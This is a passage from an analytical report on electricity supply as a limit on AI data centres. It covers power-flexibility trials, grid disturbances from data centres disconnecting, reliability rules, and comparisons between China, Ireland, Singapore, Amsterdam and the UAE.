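The classes made this easier by allowing large losses of output. In one mix, 14 of the 32 servers ran Flex 0 jobs, so the other 18 had to cut their power by about 44% if all the servers drew the same amount. Their classes allowed them to lose 44% of their output on average. Across the four mixes, the cluster could lose between 25% and 38% of its work without breaking a limit. The trial shows that software can cut power accurately and protect chosen jobs, but not that it can do so without reducing the work done. Before the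 trial, Emerald AI had also measured how each job responded to lower power, which a cloud company can't do for every customer's job.

### London, Virginia and Chicago

In a second trial, in London, the software no longer knew in advance which jobs would arrive or when they would finish. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes five days of tests on a 130 kW cluster of 96 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips, belonging to the cloud company Nebius. EPRI and National Grid, the British grid company, sent 22 requests, some without warning, containing more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met every target.

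In a replay of a 2019 lightning strike that cut off British power plants, the cluster shed about 30% of its power within 40 seconds. In other tests, it shed 40% in about a minute and held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed while lower-priority ones waited. The cluster was running training, fine-tuning and batch inference, which nobody waits for in real time, so its power was easier to cut than that of a data centre serving mostly chatbot traffic would be.

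The same researchers tried moving inference between two Oracle clusters of 80 H100 chips each, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. They limited the Ashburn chips to 375 watts each for three hours, and a load balancer, which distributes requests between servers, sent some of the work to Chicago. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. The Chicago cluster's power rose by only 3.1 kW, about 5% of its 60 kW. A benchmark program generated the requests, although Williams and colleagues refer at one point to "live inference traffic".

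CPower (2026), which is paid to arrange such cuts, reported a much deeper one, saying that servers with Nvidia's B200 chips had reduced their electricity use by up to 75% while maintaining their workloads. It did not say how many chips were involved or how long the cut lasted. A 75% reduction would leave the servers near their idle power use, so they can hardly have been doing much work at the time.

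All these clusters are tiny beside the campuses that need the power, and a 1 GW site would use more than 7,000 times as much as the London cluster. The operator of a small cluster running many jobs can pause the least urgent, but a large campus may devote most of its chips to a single training run. The largest job in Phoenix used 64 chips. When 100,000 chips work in step, slowing a quarter of them slows all the others too, so the operator has to slow or pause the whole run.

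### Agreements for gigawatts

Google has gone furthest in signing contracts. In August 2025 it agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to postpone or move machine-learning work when their grids were short of power. By March 2026 it had agreements with American utilities covering 1 GW, according to Mint's *Who is Amanda Peterson Corio?*, a profile of its head of data-centre energy. OpenAI has agreed to cut up to 1 GW from the grid draw of a planned 3.2 GW site in Georgia, CNA reports. The cut would be up to 31%, within the range that the London cluster achieved.

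Google also pays other electricity customers to reduce or shift their demand when asked. In June 2026 it agreed to fund a 100 MW group of such customers, called a virtual power plant, in PJM. Google's energy chief said that this was often faster and cheaper than making its own data centres flexible (Lutz, 2026, *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant*). By October the project had grown to more than 1 GW (Howland, 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*). Google has worked on flexible computing for years, so its choice suggests that interrupting AI work costs more than paying a factory or a household to reduce or delay its electricity use.

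Nvidia wants new sites to be able to adjust their power use. Its reference design for data centres with Vera Rubin chips includes software called DSX Flex, which adjusts chip power to grid conditions. NVIDIA and Emerald AI (2026) announced that they were working with power companies including Constellation and NextEra on sites that would start on their own generators and batteries and later use them to support the grid. S&P Global (2026) cites a 256-chip demonstration as evidence for DSX Flex. The demonstration's details match those of the Phoenix trial, so a single small test seems to support several of the industry's claims. Nvidia also planned a larger flexible site, Aurora, in Manassas, Virginia, but has not published results from it.

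In September 2026 Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI founded the AI Energy Management Alliance, which campaigns for faster grid connections for customers who make verifiable promises to cut their load. Parker (2026) says in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* that the group also wants utilities to define each site's duties before the site connects. All three founders stand to gain from faster connections.

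### When the lines are full

Cuts may have to be much deeper where transmission lines are full. In the two-line example from the section on grid connections, the new data centre would have to cut its load by two-thirds, from 300 MW to 100 MW, if a line failed, and stay at that level until engineers repaired the line. Software cut load by at most 40% in London, so the rest of the reduction would have to come from batteries, generators or switching computers off.

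Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*, simulated how much flexibility helps when power lines limit data-centre capacity. They added three data centres to a standard test network of 118 connection points and 186 lines, and calculated power flows for every hour of a year. They solved for the largest total data-centre capacity at which no line is overloaded in any hour and all the work is still completed.

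They assume that 40% of the work is interactive and can move to another site within the same hour, 20% is batch work that can wait up to six hours, and the remaining 40% must run where and when it arrives.

| Flexibility allowed | Data-centre capacity the network can host | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,635 MW | – |
| Moving work between sites | 4,884 MW | 5% |
| Delaying work | 5,621 MW | 21% |
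| Both | 6,232 MW | 34% |

Delaying work helps more than moving it to other sites, because the lines have room a few hours later, while the other sites' lines may be busy at the same time. A rough calculation gives a similar gain. If a site can move 20% of its work out of the worst hour, the same line can serve a site 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as large. Using both methods adds 362 MW more than the sum of their separate gains.

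The simulation's assumptions about the grid are optimistic. It assumes that the whole year's demand, wind and sunshine are known in advance, and it lets lines run up to their limits without checking what happens if one fails, a check that AEP Ohio's engineers must make. With both kinds of flexibility, the critical lines spend more hours near their limits, which would leave operators less margin for a fault. The pattern of work comes from a French scientific computing centre, and AI companies may have more work that can wait, or less.

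### What the cuts cost

Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is equivalent to losing 22 hours at full load. For 100,000 GPUs at $2.40 an hour, that is about $5.3 million a year. A year's delay at the same price forgoes $2.1 billion, 400 times as much, so getting power one day sooner roughly makes up for the first year of cuts. Even if the delay costs only the $950 million of profit estimated in the section on cost models, that equals the cost of 180 years of cuts.

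Lower electricity bills could also cover the cost of the lost GPU time. In PJM, a 131 MW site that drew nothing from the grid in the hours that determine its capacity charge would save about $14.6 million a year at the 2028 price, nearly three times that cost. At the 2024 price it would have saved only $1.3 million.

Data centre owners would rarely reduce their load because of electricity prices alone. PJM's price reached $1,139 per megawatt-hour on 2 July 2026, according to kilovar1959, about half the price at which switching off an H100 would become profitable. Grid operators therefore need an enforceable promise from a data centre before they can leave its demand out of their plans.

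Despite the favourable arithmetic, operators have reasons to hesitate before making that promise. They sell reliability, and 22 hours is more than 250 times the downtime that a 99.999% guarantee allows in a year. A company that rents out its halls may not control its tenants' computers, and a cloud company has to persuade customers to accept slower jobs in return for lower prices or earlier access. CNA reports that an EPRI survey found data centres could cut their peak draw by 10–30%, far less than the two-thirds in the two-line example.

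Utilities also have reasons to hesitate. Bashir and colleagues contrast cloud companies' race to market with a utility's duty to serve customers reliably. American regulators allow utilities a return on what they invest, which averaged 9.7% in 2025, so a utility may earn less if flexible customers let it build less. S&P Global expects that support for flexible operation will take a few years to become a standard requirement for large new sites, and says contracts and regulation are the bottleneck.

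### When demand vanishes without a request

Grid operators also worry about data centres that cut their load without being asked. Small changes in ordinary demand cancel out because, for example, a city's air conditioners switch on and off at different moments, even on a hot day when they all work harder. Bashir and colleagues point out that a training cluster behaves like a single machine, and can change its draw by tens to hundreds of megawatts in a second.

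Some of these changes repeat regularly. Chips in a training run may pause every 25 to 50 milliseconds to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls 20 to 40 times a second. A grid has natural frequencies, and a load that pulses near one of them can build up a much larger oscillation, as well-timed pushes do on a swing. Such oscillations can wear out the shafts of power-plant turbines. Mughees and colleagues report that in 2022–23 Dominion Energy measured an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second that lasted for months in Northern Virginia, and that investigators traced it to a single data-centre campus.

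Backup systems that work as their owners intended pose a more dramatic danger. When a line fails, voltage dips across the area for a fraction of a second. Automatic switches then reconnect the line, sometimes several times, in case the fault has cleared, and each attempt can cause another dip. Uninterruptible power supplies switch the computers to batteries during these dips, and some stay off the grid after several dips in quick succession.

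This happened in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024, when data centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid. The loss was spread over 25 to 30 substations, so no single site would have looked dangerous. Power plants could not reduce their output as quickly as the data centres disconnected, so the grid briefly had too much power. Frequency and voltage rose, which can make other equipment disconnect to protect itself and spread the disturbance.

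A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a fault on another 230-kilovolt line in the same area. Estimates of the lost demand range from just over 3 GW to the 3.8 GW given in Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026), perhaps because the load disconnected in two stages. The loss was the largest of its kind in PJM's history, although the line's protective equipment had worked correctly. Dominion said that the data centres' own controls had switched them to backup power, according to theenergynewsbeat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (2026). Operators steadied the grid within minutes, and there was no widespread blackout.

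A fast response from a flexible data centre can therefore be harmful as well as useful. CPower's servers responded to a signal in under 20 milliseconds. If gigawatts of data centres responded to the same signal that quickly, the effect on the grid would be something like the event of July 2026. The Phoenix utilities asked for a 15-minute ramp.

### Rules for staying connected

Ride-through is the ability to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. Zahedi and colleagues compared American rules for it in 2025 and found them patchy.

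| Operator or utility | Ride-through rule for large users in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Southwest Power Pool | Stay connected at 90–110% of normal voltage, and for about 0.15 seconds at 50% |
| ERCOT (proposed) | Stay connected at 90–110%; return to at least 90% of earlier demand within one second of voltage recovering |
| Dominion | Stay connected through several attempts to reconnect a line |
| AEP, Ameren, PG&E | No published voltage curve |

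ERCOT's recovery rule matters because a data centre that stays on its generators for hours leaves the grid's supply out of balance with demand. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) reports that the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to open in November 2026. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells power equipment to data centres, and argues that firm rules have not slowed construction.

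National rules are following. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, issued its highest-level alert about data centres in May 2026. It had examined about 33 GW of operating data centres and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. The Data Center Coalition replied that the rules should take account of the limits of its members' equipment and not single out one industry.

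On 16 July 2026, six days before the second Virginian event, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing sites by the end of the year. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that NERC must also propose a way to register the sites, which would make their owners directly accountable for violations. Until then, NERC's rules had applied to power plants and grid companies, and data centres had counted as ordinary customers.

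NERC's reliability standards for data centres and crypto loads passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC must submit a plan for a second set of standards by 1 March 2027.

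## Comparisons between countries with plentiful and scarce power

Some countries have far more electricity to spare than others, and a few have turned data centres away for lack of it. Comparing these countries provides a rough natural experiment. If power limits AI computing, countries with plenty of electricity should have built more AI data centres, and projects that one country refused should have moved to another.

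Countries with plentiful and scarce power also differ in other ways that affect how much data centre capacity they build. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips, most of the companies that spend heavily on AI are American, and some customers must keep their data in their own country. Any of these can hide the effect of electricity supply or be mistaken for it.

### China: more electricity, fewer advanced chips

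China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024 (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026). It is also adding power plants much faster than the United States. The Chinese figures in the table come from *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (The Star, 2026) and *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half* (Zhu, 2026). The American figures come from a federal statistical report, *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (EIA, 2026), except the one for small-scale solar, which comes from Electrek (2026).

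| New generating capacity | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, all sources | 543 GW | 59 GW, including 15 GW of batteries |
| 2025, solar | 315 GW | About 34 GW |
| 2025, wind | 119 GW | Under 6 GW |
| 2026, expected | 400 GW | 86 GW, including 24 GW of batteries but no small-scale solar |

China also added about 93 GW of coal and gas plants in 2025, Space Daily reports. Adding solar and wind brings this to 527 GW, so the Chinese total can include few batteries, if any. Excluding batteries, the United States added about 44 GW, a twelfth as much as China.

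Capacity figures overstate China's electricity supply, because solar panels and wind turbines produce well below their maximum most of the time. Xinhua (2026) reports that Chinese power plants ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full output in 2025, which is 36% of the year and 312 hours fewer than in 2024. Even so, China's electricity consumption grew by about 260 TWh in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, more than all American data centres used in 2023.

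China has much more electricity than the United States but much less AI computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14%. By that estimate, the United States had more than five times as much AI computing as China with about 40% as much electricity.

According to official figures reported by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), China's AI computing capacity reached 1.88 million petaflops in March 2026. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about one petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second, at the precision used in this count, so the total equals roughly 1.9 million H100s. At 1.31 kW each, they would need 2.5 GW. Even if Chinese chips needed twice as much power for the same computing, and the plants China added in 2025 averaged only a fifth of their maximum output, those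 plants would still supply more than 20 times as much power as all the country's AI chips need.

The total is growing quickly, though. It was 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If the 18% rise in three months continued at the same rate, the total would nearly double in a year.

China is short of advanced chips. American export controls restrict its purchases, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that its own factories made 1–4% as many AI chips as American companies produced in 2025. They conclude that China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. They also expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, whereas the Chinese state has put more than $150 billion into the AI supply chain since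 2014.

### Cheap power for inefficient chips

China has used some of its electricity to make up for worse chips. In September 2025 Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent then faced higher electricity costs, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). Local governments responded by cutting some large data centres' power bills by up to half. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer the cuts, and that sites using foreign chips do not qualify for them.

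Wccftech reports that Chinese chips are 30–50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with earlier export controls. If the worst of them need twice the electricity for the same work, a subsidy that halves the electricity price cancels the extra cost. The subsidy is unlikely to have changed how much anyone built, because in Epoch AI's model of an American site, halving the price of electricity would save only 3–4% of the yearly cost. The saving is probably larger with inefficient chips, but buying enough of them would still be the main difficulty.

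Trivium China (2025), a research firm, sees a larger advantage. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, which takes more power, and China has enough power for this. Trivium expects China's AI construction to accelerate sharply once the country solves its chip shortage. By June 2026 the bank UBS thought this might be starting. It forecast that the computing load in use at Chinese data centres would grow by 4.0 GW in 2026 and 6.7 GW in 2028, partly because high-end chips might become easier to get, according to GMT8 Press (2026). In November, however, Asianet Newsable ran a headline saying that TSMC and Samsung had reportedly suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers because of new American export rules.

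### Data centres without customers

Much of China's data centre capacity also stood idle. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a government research centre's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their processors' capacity. In 2025 TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* reported that many Chinese data centres ran at 20–30% of capacity. Both reports deal largely with ordinary processors, so they provide little evidence of how heavily China's best AI chips are used.

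The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article from an Australian policy institute, blames China's national programme "East Data, West Computing" for data centres built before they had customers. The programme sends computing work to western provinces, where power is cheap, and local governments competed to build there. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* says the western sites mostly handle jobs that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup, while eastern sites serve users in real time. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, told Malay Mail (2025) that building in remote western provinces "lacks economic justification in the first place".

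In 2025 China's state planner tightened its scrutiny of new projects. It required, for example, a signed contract to buy the computing and a minimum rate of use, and it barred local governments from small computing projects. American utilities were screening out power requests from developers without customers, while Chinese officials had to deal with data centres that already had power but lacked customers.

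Internet data services used 44% more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, Zhu reports. Data centres still take only 1.68% of the national supply, according to The Strategist, which expects this to reach 3% by 2030, still below the American share.

China's experience is good evidence that plentiful power alone does not produce AI computing. It is much weaker evidence of how much power supply limits a country that can buy all the chips it wants, because China has not been in that position during the AI boom. If export controls loosened or Chinese chip output jumped, the best test would be whether the new chips went into service without the waits that American companies face.

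### Ireland: ten years of growth and a limit

Ireland, by contrast, has a small electricity system but hosts the European headquarters and cloud data centres of several American technology companies. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes data centres' metered consumption, so the effect of restricting them is easier to follow there than almost anywhere else.

| Year | Data centres' consumption | Growth in the year | Share of metered electricity |
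|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.24 TWh | – | 5% |
| 2020 | 3.03 TWh | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4.01 TWh | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5.27 TWh | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6.34 TWh | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6.97 TWh | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.66 TWh | 10% | 23% |

Data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in Irish electricity use over the decade, while use by all other customers rose by 8%. FactCheckNI thinks the Irish share may be the highest of any country.

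Most of these sites are around Dublin, where the grid ran short of capacity. In late 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether an applicant was in a constrained area and whether it could generate its own power. For several years the grid operator, EirGrid, in effect accepted no new data centres near Dublin. Because of this pause, Song and colleagues give no lead time for Dublin, though they give one for every other city they compare.

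Since December 2025, EirGrid has instead required data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes or more (roughly 10 MW) to provide generation or storage on or near the site. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, this capacity must match the maximum grid power requested for the site. The owner must also develop additional renewable supply, and grid companies must still consider whether the grid is constrained at that location.

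An AI company could easily afford this. At the price Anthropic reportedly paid for gas generators, 100 MW would cost $200 million, less than 5% of the cost of the data centre. The wait for a turbine is a bigger obstacle, but batteries also satisfy the rule and may be quicker to get.

During the pause, developers with contracts kept building and filling data halls, and consumption rose by 45% between 2022 and 2025. But annual growth fell from 31% to 10%. Because data centres take time to build, refusals made in 2022 should have begun to slow growth in about 2024, which is when it halved. The regulator projects that contracted demand alone could raise data centres' share of electricity use to 31% by 2034. If other use stayed flat, that would mean their consumption growing by about 4.5% a year.

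Data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025, so Ireland's share of the total is falling. It is hard to judge how much of this is due to limited power supply. Most new AI sites were going to the United States anyway, and Ireland's existing cloud sites already used a lot of electricity, which makes rapid percentage growth harder. The figures cover only metered electricity, so they probably miss power that data centres generate themselves.

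### Amsterdam and Singapore

Countries short of grid capacity have to decide which customers to connect first. In west London, applicants were connected in the order they applied, and data centres along the M4 motorway helped use up the available capacity. From 2022, some housing developers there were told they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

Song and colleagues report that Amsterdam paused new data-centre projects because its grid could not take large new loads. In January 2026 the Netherlands introduced a national order of priority based on social importance, which favours housing, hospitals, schools and defence. Song and colleagues do not list data centres among the priorities, so the new rule may keep data centres out of areas where the grid is congested as effectively as the pause did.

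Singapore approved no new data centres for about three years from 2019. In 2022 it began to allow a limited amount of new capacity, and companies that meet strict efficiency standards now compete for it.

Song and colleagues' figures make it possible to compare these cities with others. The last column divides planned capacity by what is already running.

| Location | Running | Planned | Years from planning to connection | Planned ÷ running |
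|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,000 MW | 237 MW | 4 | 0.2 |
| Amsterdam | 850 MW | 250 MW | 10 | 0.3 |
| Dublin | 1,260 MW | 695 MW | None given | 0.6 |
| London | 1,290 MW | 1,300 MW | 7 | 1.0 |
| Mumbai | 750 MW | 998 MW | 2 | 1.3 |
| Tokyo | 1,200 MW | 1,705 MW | 10 | 1.4 |
| Frankfurt | 800 MW | 1,228 MW | 7 | 1.5 |
| Virginia | 11,300 MW | 37,500 MW | 7 | 3.3 |
| Dallas | 1,800 MW | 10,000 MW | 2.5 | 5.6 |

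The three places that refused or rationed data centres have the smallest pipelines for their size. Tokyo's wait is as long as Amsterdam's, yet developers plan almost seven times as much there. A long queue seems to deter developers much less than a refusal does. However, planned projects may not be built, and a long queue can include speculative ones that a ban would remove. Singapore's small pipeline may also reflect its shortage of land.

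### The United Arab Emirates: energy, capital and speed

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has tried to attract AI companies with energy and state money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project there takes about 22 months from approval to running its first chips, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to give AI sites priority.

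In a financial model of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries, the UAE ranks as the best place to build, with a site worth 3.5% more over its life than an American one. A year's delay would cost the American site about $550 million, while doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. The ranking depends heavily on timelines, which the researchers estimated partly by judgement, with moderate to low confidence outside the United States. They assume a grid connection takes 39 months in India, while Song and colleagues give two years for Mumbai.

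The UAE has much less AI capacity running than the ranking might suggest. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW campus there, Stargate UAE, in May 2025, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues do not estimate the country's working AI capacity, but the shares they give for 2025 set a rough ceiling. The United States and China together had 89% of the world's advanced AI computing, leaving 11% for all other countries. If shares of power matched shares of computing, that 11% would be about 3 GW of the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates for late 2025. The European Union had up to 5 of those 11 percentage points, and the UAE shared the rest with Britain, Japan, India and others.

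War has since made the Gulf riskier. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. If the conflict delays projects by a year and raises building and insurance costs, the UAE falls to sixth place in the model, 7.8% behind the United States. This result may be optimistic, because the researchers assume a yearly premium of 1% of the capital cost but cite an estimate that war insurance had risen nineteen-fold to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that price, insuring even a fifth of a site's value would cost as much as the premium in the model.

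The UAE is a poor test of the effect of plentiful power alone, because it also offers money and fast permits. It depends on American companies for advanced chips, and the US government controls their export.

### Did projects move?

There is little direct evidence that projects refused in one country moved to another. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that some developers are reportedly turning to Belgium because Germany's grid is congested, but they name no projects and give no capacity figures. Frankfurt's planned data centre capacity is still one and a half times its operating capacity.

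Singapore, where power is scarce, paused approvals for new data centres. Developers have since built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, from which they can serve customers in Singapore with little network delay. Johor also has cheaper land and power, so some developers would probably have gone there without the pause.

Developers have avoided obstacles by choosing friendlier US states, which is easier than moving abroad because they keep the same customers, the same access to chips and much the same law. This may be why a seven-year wait for power in Virginia has not sent large numbers of projects to other countries.

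In the Carnegie model, revenue from customers affects a site's value more than power supply does. Raising revenue by 5% adds about 8.5% to the site's value, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. The model assumes equal revenue everywhere, but in January 2026 the cloud price of older Nvidia chips varied by about 10% among most of the countries, and was 23% higher in South Korea. A country where building takes longer can therefore still be the better location if its customers pay more. Privacy laws also keep some computing in the customers' own country. Training an AI model doesn't require nearby users, so it should be easier to move, but the largest training clusters are still mostly in the United States.

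Available power has not been enough to attract AI data centres either. France has identified four sites beside power stations that could connect almost immediately, and the UAE's investment fund MGX is backing a data-centre venture there worth more than $30 billion. Yet in June 2026, Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Mumbai has the shortest wait in the table above and costs $6–7 million per megawatt to build in, but developers plan almost 38 times as much capacity in Virginia, where building costs $11–12 million per megawatt.

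Countries with spare power can also run short. Finland ranks near the top in the Carnegie model, helped by a surplus of wind power, and Denmark has courted developers with low taxes and quick permits. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the IEA's November outlook, the data centre capacity planned in each country now far exceeds the peak demand its grid can support. Denmark's grid operator has stopped accepting new applications.
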